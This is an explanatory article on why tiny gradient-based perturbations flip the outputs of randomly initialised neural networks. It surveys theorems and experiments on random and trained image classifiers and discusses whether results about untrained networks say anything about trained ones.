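# What attacks on untrained toy networks show about trained systems

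## What does it mean to fool a network that was never trained?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Used as a classifier, it takes an input, such as an image, and outputs a class, such as "cat" or "the digit 7". In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that a change too small for a person to notice could make an accurate classifier give the wrong class. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and many papers on attacks and defences have followed.

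One branch of that literature deals with untrained networks, whose weights are still the random numbers from which training would have started. Tiny perturbations change the output of these networks too, as theorists have proved for several designs. Whether this matters for trained systems depends partly on what "fooling" a network means, and the word has two meanings.

### Weights, scores and the decision boundary

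The input to a network is a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, 3,072 in all, and this count is the input dimension, written d. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study about the simplest network there is, with a single hidden layer of k neurons:

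f(x) = (1/√k) · [a₁ max(0, w₁·x) + … + aₖ max(0, wₖ·x)]

In the formula, each neuron has a weight vector w with d entries. It multiplies each entry by the matching number in the input x and adds up the products. It then applies ReLU, which changes a negative total to zero and leaves a positive total unchanged. The network gives each of the k results a plus or minus sign (the coefficients a), adds them, and rescales the sum.

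A two-class network outputs one number, the score f(x), and the sign of the score determines the class. A ten-class network computes ten scores and picks the class with the highest. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the class switches, which for two classes is where f(x) = 0. An input's distance to the boundary is the size of the smallest perturbation that moves it across.

Before training, a program fills the weights with random numbers. A standard recipe draws each one from a bell curve centred on zero, with a variance of one divided by the number of inputs to that layer. Daniely and Schacham (2020) explain in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* that, if the numbers in the input are of ordinary size, this scaling keeps the totals at every neuron, however deep, at an ordinary size too.

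Training adjusts a network's weights using examples with correct labels and a loss function L(θ, x, y), which is high when a network with weights θ does badly at giving input x its label y. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. An untrained network still has a decision boundary, because f is positive or negative almost everywhere, but the random draw of the weights determines where that boundary lies.

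### How an attack works

An attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input without changing the weights. Two common measures of δ's size are the ℓ2 norm, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), which is its straight-line length, and the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the input. The budget ε is the largest norm δ may have.

For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 colour images in ten classes, researchers often set an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which lets each brightness value, on a scale from 0 to 255, change by up to 8. Another common choice is an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, with brightness rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A perturbation that uses the whole ℓ∞ budget on all 3,072 numbers has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. This difference matters because experiments often use ℓ∞, while the earlier theorems on random networks use ℓ2, as Montanari and Wu (2022) observe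 in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*.

The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, is a list of d numbers showing how the loss responds to a small change in each part of the input. FGSM uses only the signs of these numbers, moving every number in the input by ε, up where an increase would raise the loss and down where a decrease would. If the loss were linear in the input, no other perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget could raise it more. In the best-known example, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, changed how the trained image classifier GoogLeNet classified a photograph of a panda.

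Real loss functions bend, so a single long step can miss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The projection Π enforces the budget. Under an ℓ∞ budget, it clips every number to within ε of its original value. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from many random starting points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This remains unproven, and a failed attack doesn't prove that no perturbation could fool the network.

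Clean accuracy is the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly with no attack. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the worst attack *found* within the budget, so a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. To reduce this problem, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) tests every model on its leaderboard with the same ensemble of attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examines 186 models from that leaderboard, all of them adversarially trained, meaning trained on perturbed inputs. On CIFAR-10, even the most robust of these falls from a clean accuracy of 93.6% to a robust accuracy of 75.28% at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

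An attacker who lacks the target's weights can compute a perturbation on another network and try it on the target. If it fools the target too, the perturbation is said to transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained networks on each. Perturbations computed on one network caused an error rate of only 5.9% on a network of the same design trained on the other half, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations by roughly two thirds, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of the larger size.

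### A flip is not yet an error

Szegedy and colleagues started from networks that work. One of their digit classifiers had a test error of 1.64%. They took a correctly classified image x, picked a wrong class l, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to class(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

An average distortion of 0.058 per pixel reduced that digit classifier's accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified about half of them correctly. It was surprising that the small distortion changed the network's answers, because a change that slight cannot turn a picture of a 3 into a picture of an 8.

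Bubeck and colleagues use a different definition, and it is typical of the theory of random networks. A perturbation δ is adversarial at x if

‖δ‖ ≪ ‖x‖ and sign(f(x)) ≠ sign(f(x + δ))

The input x can be any point at distance √d from the origin, and it doesn't have to be a picture of anything. The definition doesn't use a label, and none exists for a network with random weights.

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorted the definitions then in use by what each compares with the network's answer to the perturbed input x′. Below, h is the network's answer and c is the correct answer.

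| Definition | The attack succeeds if | Correct label needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | none |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | that of the original input |
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | that of the perturbed input |

Prediction change is a flip. The other two definitions are forms of error, since both compare the network with a correct answer. Diochnos and colleagues place the 2013 work under prediction change, which is right if we go by the formula alone. The flips in that work were also errors, because the network was correct to begin with and the perturbation was too small to change what the image showed. Under those conditions, all three definitions agree.

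Without them, the definitions can disagree completely. Suppose the correct rule is that an application passes if all three boxes on a form are ticked, and a classifier has learned exactly this rule. Removing one tick from a complete form flips its answer, as it should. Across all eight ways to fill in the form, the fewest changes needed to flip the answer average 1.625, according to a formula that Diochnos and colleagues derive for rules of this type. But no number of changes will produce an error, because the classifier is always right.

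An untrained network has no task, so a flipped output is not an error. An experimenter could still score its answers on labelled digits, but the labels had no part in setting the weights. Averaged over random draws of the weights, such a network is right about half the time on a two-class problem, and an attack that flips every answer corrects as many as it spoils. The attack formulas also need an adjustment, since FGSM and PGD both require a label y. Daniely and Schacham use the sign of the network's original output instead, so the attack pushes the score toward the opposite sign.

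All this is easy to miss because both literatures use the term "adversarial examples". Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, conceded that the term had no standard definition and preferred one tied to a standard of correct behaviour. Few theorems on random networks would meet that definition. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, open with a picture of a panda and a network that gives an "incorrect output" for a near-identical picture. Their theorem, about a type of network common in image work, is a strong result, but it shows only that one gradient step changes the sign of the score with probability at least 0.95, not that the new sign is incorrect.

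### A typical demonstration, and what people conclude from it

A toy model is a network much smaller or simpler than the system it stands for. The usual demonstration on an untrained one takes a few lines of code. The code gives a small network random weights, picks an input, and records the class the network assigns to it. It then computes the gradient of that class's score with respect to the input and changes the input by one step in the direction that lowers the score. The network then assigns the changed input to a different class.

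For each network size, Bubeck and colleagues drew 100 sets of random weights, tried 100 random inputs on each, and searched along the gradient for the smallest step that changed the sign of the output. When the network had one hidden layer and both the input dimension and the number of neurons were above 50, the sign changed in all 10,000 cases. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way once they were large enough. The steps were also short. According to the theorem that the experiment accompanies, a step of the order of ‖x‖/√d is enough, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector and d is its dimension. For an input of 3,072 numbers, that is about 2% of the vector's length, up to a constant factor.

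Someone who watches this happen might conclude any of the following:

1. The attack code works. It computes the gradient correctly and moves the input in a direction that changes the output.
2. Networks of this design are sensitive at their initial weights. Montanari and Wu read their own theorem in this way, as a statement about the function a network computes at initialisation.
3. Trained systems are vulnerable.

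The claim about trained systems is by far the most ambitious, and researchers do make it. Daniely and Schacham write that their theorem "can be seen as an explanation to the abundance of adversarial examples", meaning those found in practice. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, describes a line of work with the same aim. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, accept the theorems but dispute what they are evidence for, objecting that "trained networks are clearly not random" and that a property of random networks may not hold after training. The following sections examine which of the three conclusions follow from flipping a toy network's output, and under what conditions.

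## Why does a small nudge flip a random network?

A small nudge flips a random network's output for two reasons. First, an input made of many numbers almost always lies close to the decision boundary, relative to its own length. A function with no hidden layer is enough to explain this short distance. Second, the network is almost linear near the input, so a single step along the gradient carries the input across the boundary.

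### One random linear function

Let f(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, and let the sign of f be the class. The weights are random, and the standard recipe for drawing them gives each a variance of 1/d here. The input is scaled to length √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1.

The score f(x) is then about 1 in size, whatever the dimension. Each term wᵢxᵢ has mean zero and variance xᵢ²/d. The variances of independent terms add, and the xᵢ² sum to d, so f(x) follows a bell curve with variance 1. The gradient of f is w. Its squared length is a sum of d squares that average 1/d each, so its length is also close to 1 for large d.

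An attacker who moves the input a distance r straight along the gradient, or straight against it, changes the score by r‖w‖. Bringing the score to zero therefore takes

distance to the boundary = |f(x)| / ‖w‖ ≈ |f(x)|

Half of a standard bell curve lies within 0.67 of its centre, so the median distance is about 0.67. The input has length √d, so the median distance is 0.67/√d of that length.

| Input | d | Median distance, as a share of the input's length |
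|---|---|---|
| Ten numbers | 10 | 21% |
| MNIST digit, 28 by 28 | 784 | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10 image, 32 by 32 in colour | 3,072 | 1.2% |
| Photograph, 224 by 224 in colour | 150,528 | 0.17% |

At d = 10 the perturbation is not small. The exact median there is nearer 23%, because ten weights are too few for the length of w to reliably be close to 1. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) calls this behaviour of linear functions the key fact underlying the phenomenon, and credits the observation to Daniely and Schacham.

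In the score of an ordinary input, the d terms wᵢxᵢ are each about 1/√d in size, but their signs are random, so most of them cancel and the total is about 1. An attacker can avoid this cancellation by raising or lowering each number by ε according to the sign of its weight, which is the FGSM step for a linear function. This shifts the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), or about 0.8·ε·√d. Because the shift grows with the dimension while the original score stays about the same size, a small ε can flip the score's sign when d is large.

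The standard CIFAR-10 budgets are large by this measure. If an image's brightness values have a root mean square of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, its score under a random linear function has a standard deviation of 0.5 across draws of the weights. If we ignore the limits of the brightness scale, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can flip the sign of the score for 68% of draws, and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can flip it for more than 99%.

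Geometrically, the relative distance |f(x)| / (‖w‖‖x‖) is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the input and the weight vector. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular, and an input exactly perpendicular to w lies on the boundary.

In these formulas, d counts the numbers in the input, regardless of how much the image shows. Doubling a picture's height and width by repeating its pixels quadruples d and halves the relative distance, though the picture contains nothing new. Adding classes also shortens the distance. With ten random linear scores instead of one, the average distance to the nearest boundary falls from about 0.80 to about 0.38, because the highest score must stay above nine others.

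A better attack would not flip the output with a much smaller perturbation. For a linear function, the shortest path to the boundary is along w, and Daniely and Mehalel point out that, with high probability, a flip requires a perturbation of at least the order of ‖x‖/√d. A similar lower bound holds for deep random networks.

### Noise of the same length does almost nothing

A perturbation this short usually works only if it points the right way. If δ has length 0.67 and a direction chosen at random, without looking at the weights, the change in the score, w·δ, is again a sum of terms with random signs, and its typical size is 0.67/√d. At d = 3,072 that is 0.012, compared with a score of about 1. At this dimension, a random step of length 0.67 flips about 0.4% of cases, while a gradient step of the same length flips half.

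Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, proved that noise must be about √d times longer than the distance to the boundary to change the class given by a linear classifier with random weights, where d is the number of input dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, this factor is about 55. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) gives the same factor for nonlinear classifiers if the decision boundary curves little near the input.

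The 2016 work also covers an attacker who can optimise only within m randomly chosen directions. This attacker needs a perturbation √(d/m) times as long as an unrestricted attacker does, which is about 5.5 times as long for d = 3,072 and m = 100. So even fairly limited control over the direction recovers most of the advantage over noise.

As the dimension grows, a smaller step along the gradient, relative to the input's length, is thus enough to cross the decision boundary, while random noise becomes nearly harmless. A classifier can pass every random-noise test and still change its answer after a single gradient step.

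### Adding a hidden layer

With a hidden layer of ReLU neurons, f is no longer linear. Neurons switch on and off as the input moves, and each switch changes the gradient. Bubeck and colleagues proved that these changes hardly matter over short distances. Their proof follows the linear calculation and adds a bound on how much the gradient can change.

A random network's score f(x) is typically about 0.7 in size, however many neurons the network has. Each neuron receives a total w·x that follows a bell curve with variance 1, so its average square after ReLU is 1/2. The random plus and minus signs in the output layer make the contributions of different neurons cancel on average, so the average of f(x)² is also 1/2, which has a square root of about 0.7.

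The gradient must also not be too short. It equals 1/√k times the sum of the weight vectors of the neurons that are switched on, each with a plus or minus sign. About half of the k neurons are on, and their weight vectors have length about 1 and are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the squared length of the gradient is also about 1/2.

The weights in this sum also determine which neurons are on, which complicates the argument. Bubeck and colleagues handle this by splitting each weight vector into a part along x and a part perpendicular to x. Only the part along x determines whether the neuron is on. The perpendicular part is still an independent random draw, and it makes the gradient long enough by itself.

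The score and the gradient have both shrunk by the same factor, so their ratio is the same as for the linear function. If the network were exactly linear near x, the median distance to the boundary would again be 0.67.

The network is close enough to linear because a small step switches few of its neurons. A step of length r in a fixed direction changes a neuron's total by about r/√d, and the neuron switches only if its total was already within about that distance of zero. At d = 3,072, a step of length 1 switches roughly 0.6% of the neurons.

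But the attacker chooses the direction after seeing the weights, and might find one that switches unusually many neurons. The proof therefore has to cover all short steps at once. Bubeck and colleagues lay a fine grid of points over the neighbourhood of x and show that a large change in the gradient is so improbable at any single point that the probabilities add up to very little over the whole grid. They then bound how much the gradient can change between the points. A wider network needs a finer grid, which is why the argument fails when the number of neurons grows exponentially with d.

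The pieces fit together in one inequality. For a positive score, and with Δ standing for the largest change in the gradient within reach of the step,

f(x − η∇f(x)) ≤ f(x) − η‖∇f(x)‖ · (‖∇f(x)‖ − Δ)

On the right-hand side, f(x) is at most a constant, ‖∇f(x)‖ is at least a constant, and Δ is small. A moderate step size η therefore makes that side negative, so f changes sign. The attacker doesn't have to choose η precisely, because the inequality holds for every η from a constant up to a constant multiple of √d.

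The theorem establishes how the distance scales with d, but its constants are very loose. In the proof for smooth activations (like ReLU but without the corner at zero), the guaranteed step length is at least 64·√log(1/γ), where γ is the allowed probability of failure. For γ = 0.05 this is about 111, twice the length of a CIFAR-10-sized input and too long to count as a small perturbation.

The evidence that short steps suffice in networks of realistic size comes from the experiments, where the average size of the smallest η that changed the sign stayed roughly constant as d and k grew, as did the length of the gradient. The 100% flip rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search allowed η up to 20. With a gradient of length 0.7, that means a step of length 14, while the input at d = 50 has length 7.

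Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in a 2014 paper that adversarial examples arise because neural networks are too linear. Bubeck and colleagues regard their own theorems as a theoretical confirmation of this idea, but the theorems confirm it only for random networks, and the 2014 paper was about trained ones.

### One direction for every input

The gradient step depends on the input, since different inputs switch on different neurons. Bubeck and colleagues remark that for ReLU networks the attacker can do without this dependence. The direction

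v = (1/√k) · (a₁w₁ + … + aₖwₖ)

adds up the weight vectors of all the neurons, on or off, with their signs. It does not involve x at all, and a step along it also changes the sign of the score.

ReLU is the sum of a linear part and a symmetric part: max(0, t) = t/2 + |t|/2. Across all the neurons, the t/2 parts add up to ½ v·x, a linear function of the input x whose gradient is the same everywhere. The |t|/2 parts add up to a function whose gradient varies with x but is nearly perpendicular to v at a typical input. Moving the input along v therefore changes the score at a rate of about 1/2, almost regardless of where the input is.

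The gradient gives a rate of about 0.71, so an attacker who uses the fixed direction v needs a step about 1.4 times as long. The median step rises from 0.67 to 0.95, which is 1.7% of the input's length at d = 3,072. The attacker still has to know which class the network currently assigns in order to decide whether to add or subtract v.

Some perturbations, called universal, fool a classifier on many images at once. Bubeck and colleagues mention that those found in practice generalise across both inputs and networks. The direction v generalises only across inputs, because it is built from one network's weights. A second network with independently drawn weights has its own v, almost perpendicular to the first. A perturbation computed on the first network therefore acts like random noise on the second, and we have seen that random noise has little effect. This argument can't explain why perturbations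 transfer between trained networks.

### Deeper, wider and convolutional networks

Between 2020 and 2026, theorists extended the result from one architecture to another. Each theorem has its own conditions.

| Result | Networks covered | Condition on the widths | How to find the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham, 2020 | Fully connected, ReLU, fixed depth | Each layer much narrower than the one before | Follow the gradient in very small steps |
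| Bubeck and colleagues, 2021 | One hidden layer, ReLU or smooth | Less than exponential in d | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues, 2021 | Fully connected, ReLU, fixed depth | No exponential gap between layers | One gradient step |
| Montanari and Wu, 2022 | Fully connected, almost any activation, fixed depth | All widths grow with d, no upper limit | One gradient step |
| Daniely, 2025 | Convolutional, ReLU, fixed depth | No upper limit | No method given |
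| Daniely and Mehalel, 2026 | Convolutional, smooth activations, fixed depth | Limited growth from layer to layer | One gradient step |

Daniely and Schacham's proof does not require the network to be nearly linear. When a random layer has far fewer outputs than inputs, its weight matrix can produce a change in any output direction from an input change of comparable size. They showed that this remains true after deleting the columns that belong to switched-off neurons, as long as a fixed fraction remains. The gradient therefore never becomes small near the input, though its direction may change. An attacker who keeps following it changes the score steadily until the sign flips. The proof requires each layer to be much narrower than the one before, which is true of few practical networks. They conjectured that this condition was unnecessary and that convolutional networks would behave in the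 same way.

Bartlett and colleagues removed most of the width condition. They also showed that for a ReLU network without bias terms (constants added to the neurons' totals), the score f(x) always equals ∇f(x)·x, and that at a fixed input the gradient of a random network points in a uniformly random direction. At any depth, the ratio |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖ therefore has the same distribution as for a random linear function, with a median of about 0.67. Depth affects only how far the input can move before the gradient changes.

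Bartlett and colleagues again use grids of points to control that change. All the information that reaches a given layer has passed through the narrowest layer before it, the bottleneck. A ball of perturbed inputs starts with d dimensions, but past the bottleneck its image has no more dimensions than the bottleneck has neurons, so a grid over the image needs far fewer points than a grid over the original ball. The proof cuts the network into segments at its bottlenecks and handles each segment separately.

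The resulting theorem applies only to networks far wider than any physical network. The proof assumes that the narrowest of the ℓ hidden layers has at least (C·ℓ·log d_max)^(240ℓ) neurons, where d_max is the largest width and C is a constant. Even with C = 1, a single hidden layer and a largest width of 3,072, this number has more than 200 digits. The theorem shows that sensitivity does not depend on an unusual architecture. The evidence for how deeper networks behave at ordinary sizes again comes from the experiments of Bubeck and colleagues.

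Some limit on depth is necessary. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that when the number of layers grows as a power of d, a random ReLU network can be so close to constant that its sign never changes. Each random ReLU layer makes the representations of two different inputs more alike. If two inputs are perpendicular, the cosine of the angle between their representations is 0.32 after one wide layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it keeps rising towards 1. In a deep enough network, linear extrapolation from the gradient still places the boundary about 0.67 away, but the gradient changes long before the step gets there, and the input never reaches a different class.

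Montanari and Wu caution that this is not useful robustness, since a network that assigns every input to one class has no boundary to cross. They expect that a very deep random network that used both classes would still have adversarial examples, though a single gradient step might no longer be enough to find them.

Their own theorem has no upper limit on width. They wanted to remove the limit because very wide random networks behave like Gaussian processes, a well-understood family of random functions, and much of the theory of deep learning relies on this comparison. The theorem rules out the possibility, left open by the earlier width limits, that exponentially wide networks are more robust than merely wide ones.

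The proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, rather than in every direction around the input. It splits the weights as before. Once the neurons' totals at x are known, the parts of the weights perpendicular to x keep their original random distribution, so Montanari and Wu can directly compute the score after the step. Because the result is more general, the guarantees are weaker, and for most activations they show only that the success probability tends to 1, without giving a rate. For activations of bounded slope they give a rate, but one term in the failure probability shrinks only as d^(−1/4), which at d = 3,072 is still 0.13 before multiplying by an unspecified constant.

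They also give an example in which the attack fails. Suppose each neuron outputs max(0, t − 1), where t is its total, and the input is much shorter than √d. All the totals then fall well below 1, so every neuron outputs zero and a small perturbation changes nothing. With ReLU, the length of the input doesn't matter, because scaling the input only scales the output.

Proofs for convolutional networks took longer. A convolutional layer applies one small set of weights at every position of an image, so it contains far less independent randomness than a fully connected layer of the same size, and the earlier proofs rely on that independence.

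Daniely avoided the difficulty with a symmetry argument. Applying one rotation to the channel values at every position has the same effect as rotating the first layer's weights, and the distribution of those random weights is unchanged by rotation. One can therefore treat the fixed input as a random draw from all its rotated versions. By an isoperimetric inequality, if both classes occupy a fair share of such a set in high dimensions, nearly every point in the set lies close to the border between them. The argument proves that a nearby flip exists but doesn't show how to find it.

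For activations symmetric about zero, such as the hyperbolic tangent, only the first layer has to be random. The later layers can have any weights, as long as they are independent of the first. Training would break that independence because it fits all the layers to one another.

The dimension in Daniely's bound is the number of channels per position, not the number of pixels. A colour image has three channels, which is far too few for the bound to be useful at the input of an ordinary image classifier.

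Daniely and Mehalel reduced the distance to the order of ‖x‖/√N, where N is the number of entries in the input, and showed that one gradient step is enough to cause the flip. They follow the same plan as Bubeck and colleagues. If the score is at most a, the gradient at x has length at least C, and the gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C, then a step of that length against the gradient lowers the score by at least 4a/3, which makes it negative.

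The hard part is showing that a random convolutional layer doesn't stretch any perturbation too much. Daniely and Mehalel split the layer's input into frequencies, as one would split a sound. A convolution acts on each frequency separately, so they can replace one very large matrix with many small ones and apply standard results on random matrices to each.

The theorem does not cover ReLU networks, although the two authors conjecture that it holds for them too. It also requires the number of channels, including input channels, to exceed a multiple of the logarithm of the number of positions. A colour photograph has three channels at any resolution, so the theorem as stated does not cover large photographs.

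### What is random and what is fixed

All of these theorems have the same form, except Daniely and Schacham's corollary about input distributions. An input x is fixed before the weights are drawn, and with high probability over the draw, a small perturbation of x changes the sign of the output.

It matters that the input is chosen before the weights are drawn, because the theorems do not imply that every input to a typical random network is near the boundary. For the linear function f(x) = w·x, an input that points in the same direction as w is as far from the boundary as an input of its length can be, and flipping it takes a perturbation as long as the input itself. Such inputs exist for every draw of the weights, but an input chosen before the draw will almost never be one of them.

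Because x is arbitrary, the result extends to any collection of inputs chosen in advance. Daniely and Schacham state the corollary that, for any input distribution, most inputs lie close to the boundary of most random networks. They contrast this with theorems that assume the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere or a cube, where any classifier that uses both classes substantially must have most inputs near its boundary. The problem in those theorems comes from the data, whereas in random networks it comes from the weights and arises even for tasks that some other classifier solves robustly.

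Suppose a classifier only has to tell apart two pictures, one in which all 3,072 numbers are +1 and one in which all are −1. A classifier that averages the numbers is always right, and an attacker must move either picture by its entire length to reach the boundary. A random linear function flips on the same pictures after a median change of 1.2% of that length.

The theorems involve no task or labels, but they require the weights to be independent of the input. Training removes that independence because it fits the weights to the inputs and their labels. In the two-picture task, it would turn w towards the direction in which all the numbers are equal, where a random draw almost never points. Some later results allow the weights to move a little from their initial values, but the proofs from 2020 to 2026 described here apply only to networks before training begins.

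## Does training move the decision boundary closer?

Besides proving results about random networks, researchers can measure a network's distance to the decision boundary before and after training. In the most direct comparison, training left the distance about the same on one set of images and cut it to roughly a third on another. This is the best experimental evidence that random networks are informative about trained ones, but it is weaker than it looks because several unrelated mechanisms put the boundary at about the same distance.

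### A lower limit on the distance

The theorems on random networks described so far give an upper bound on the distance to the boundary by showing that some perturbation of the order of ‖x‖/√d flips the output. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2021) proved a lower bound in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*. In a random network with very wide hidden layers, any perturbation that flips the output for a given input has, with high probability, a size of at least about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The result covers almost any mixture of convolutional, fully connected and pooling layers. It also holds in every ℓp norm, provided one measures the input and the perturbation in the same norm.

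De Palma and colleagues call this a robustness guarantee. Daniely and Schacham proved an upper bound of the same kind, but their title says that most ReLU networks "suffer" from adversarial perturbations. Both descriptions fit, because whether a distance of about 1/√d (1.8% for d = 3,072) is safe depends on the attacker's budget.

The proof starts from the fact that a very wide random network behaves like a Gaussian process. Its score is a sum of a great many small random contributions, so the scores at any finite list of inputs follow a joint bell curve. A function K(x, y), the kernel, describes this curve completely. The variance of the score at x is K(x, x), and the variance of the difference between the scores at x and y is K(x, x) − 2K(x, y) + K(y, y). De Palma and colleagues show that random networks have two properties, for some constants C and M:

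- The standard deviation of the score at x is at least C‖x‖.
- The standard deviation of the difference between the scores at x and y is at most M·C‖x − y‖.

So the score is usually large for a long input, and it changes slowly as the input moves.

Suppose the score at x is s. At nearby inputs the score is approximately s plus a random fluctuation, which is zero at x and grows with distance. The sign can change only where the fluctuation is larger than |s|. To bound the fluctuation within a distance r of x, the proof counts the small balls needed to cover that region. Dudley's theorem, a standard result, uses this count to bound the average of the largest fluctuation by a quantity proportional to r, apart from logarithmic factors. The Borell–TIS inequality then shows that the largest fluctuation rarely exceeds its average by much. A flip within r therefore almost always requires |s| to be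 below a threshold proportional to r. The score at x follows a bell curve, which is nearly flat around its centre, so the chance of such a small score is also proportional to r.

The resulting formula is explicit but loose. A random linear function is a Gaussian process with M = 1, so it can be used to check the formula. With 3,072 inputs, the formula guarantees an ℓ2 distance of only about 0.004 with probability 1/2, while the true median is 0.67. The guarantee weakens in proportion to M, which depends on how much the network shrinks the image. For example, M is 4 if the image has 32 by 32 positions and the last layer before the output stage has 8 by 8.

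The same method gives a much longer distance for a direction chosen without looking at the weights. With M = 1, an input can move by 3% of its length in such a direction with at most a 5% chance of a flip. The 3% does not shrink as the dimension grows.

### The same design before and after training

To test the scaling, De Palma and colleagues drew 200 random networks for each input dimension d and attacked each network at 10 random points. They ran three or four attack algorithms per norm and kept the smallest perturbation that worked. From about d = 100 upwards, the median distances followed the predicted curves closely. This held for a small residual network (a convolutional design in which some connections skip layers) and for three other designs.

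They then trained the residual network on two-class problems. For MNIST, it had to separate odd digits from even ones. For CIFAR-10, it had to separate airplanes, birds, deer, frogs and ships from cars, cats, dogs, horses and trucks. Test accuracy was 99.4% on MNIST and 82.5% on CIFAR-10.

Training barely changed the median ℓ1 distance on MNIST digits and reduced it by a factor of about three on CIFAR-10 images. Measurements on random networks alone would therefore have predicted the size of the perturbation needed on trained networks fairly well. But each dataset has a fixed input dimension d, so this comparison tests the size of the distance, not how it scales with d.

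Training moved the decision boundary on MNIST closer to images made of random pixels, even though its distance from real digits stayed the same. There is no reason to expect a random network to treat digits and noise differently.

A finer test showed a similar split. If the chance of a flip is proportional to r, the share of images an attacker can flip should grow linearly with the distance allowed. In the trained networks, random images followed this line over most of the range. Training and test images deviated from it at the smallest distances as well as the largest, because the networks classified most of them with high confidence and few lay very close to the boundary.

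De Palma and colleagues offer several explanations for the difference between the datasets. MNIST digits all have a black background and fill the frame similarly, which may make it easier for a network to place them far from the boundary. CIFAR-10 photographs vary much more. The CIFAR-10 networks also overfitted (their accuracy was 16.3 percentage points higher on training images than on test images) and may have relied on noise-like signals.

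De Palma and colleagues' remaining explanation concerns the training method. Suppose that a random network, instead of people, had labelled the training images, and that a second random network were then drawn from those that agree with all the labels. This is a form of Bayesian inference. Averaged over all the labels the first network might have given, the second has the same distribution as a network drawn with no conditions, so the guarantee covers it. Ordinary training uses gradient descent instead, and De Palma and colleagues cite evidence that this produces less robust networks than Bayesian inference does.

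They conjecture that a similar guarantee holds for networks trained in the ordinary way, if the labels look typical of what a random network would produce. Some condition of this kind is necessary, because a network that learns different labels for two nearly identical images must put a boundary between them. It is not known whether human labels are typical in this sense. Atypical labels could explain the drop on CIFAR-10, but so could overfitting.

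### Following the boundary through training

Comparing only the start and end of training misses what happens in between. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, measured the distance to the decision boundary after every epoch, or full pass through the training images. Their attack, DeepFool, treats the class scores as linear around the current point and steps to the nearest boundary of that linear model. It repeats this until the class changes. The length of the total step is an upper estimate of the distance.

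Mickisch and colleagues measured the average distance from images to the decision boundary during training on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. With random weights, the images lay very close to the boundary. The average distance jumped during the first epoch, then fell, steeply at first and more slowly later. The CIFAR-10 results were left for a later version of the paper.

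So training moves the boundary away from the images and then back towards them. Mickisch and colleagues emphasise the return, concluding that the closeness of the boundary "is created during training" and that neither the initial weights nor the architecture determines it in advance. But in their own work the images were also close to the boundary before training began, which fits poorly with this conclusion. Still, random weights cannot explain the later decline in distance.

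Mickisch and colleagues suggest that misclassified images partly explain why the boundary gets closer to the images during training. Misclassified images lie much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and the loss penalises the network for them, so training pushes the boundary towards them. Once the boundary passes such an image, the image counts as correct but still lies just inside the boundary. The boundary also moved closer to correctly classified images, by more than these newly correct images can account for.

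Mickisch and colleagues found that distances to the decision boundary fell while the test error was still improving, so overfitting explains the drop poorly. A lack of capacity explains it no better, because networks of the same design kept most of their distance when the team replaced half of each training batch with images perturbed by PGD. On MNIST, the average ℓ2 distance for these networks was nearly twice that for networks trained ordinarily.

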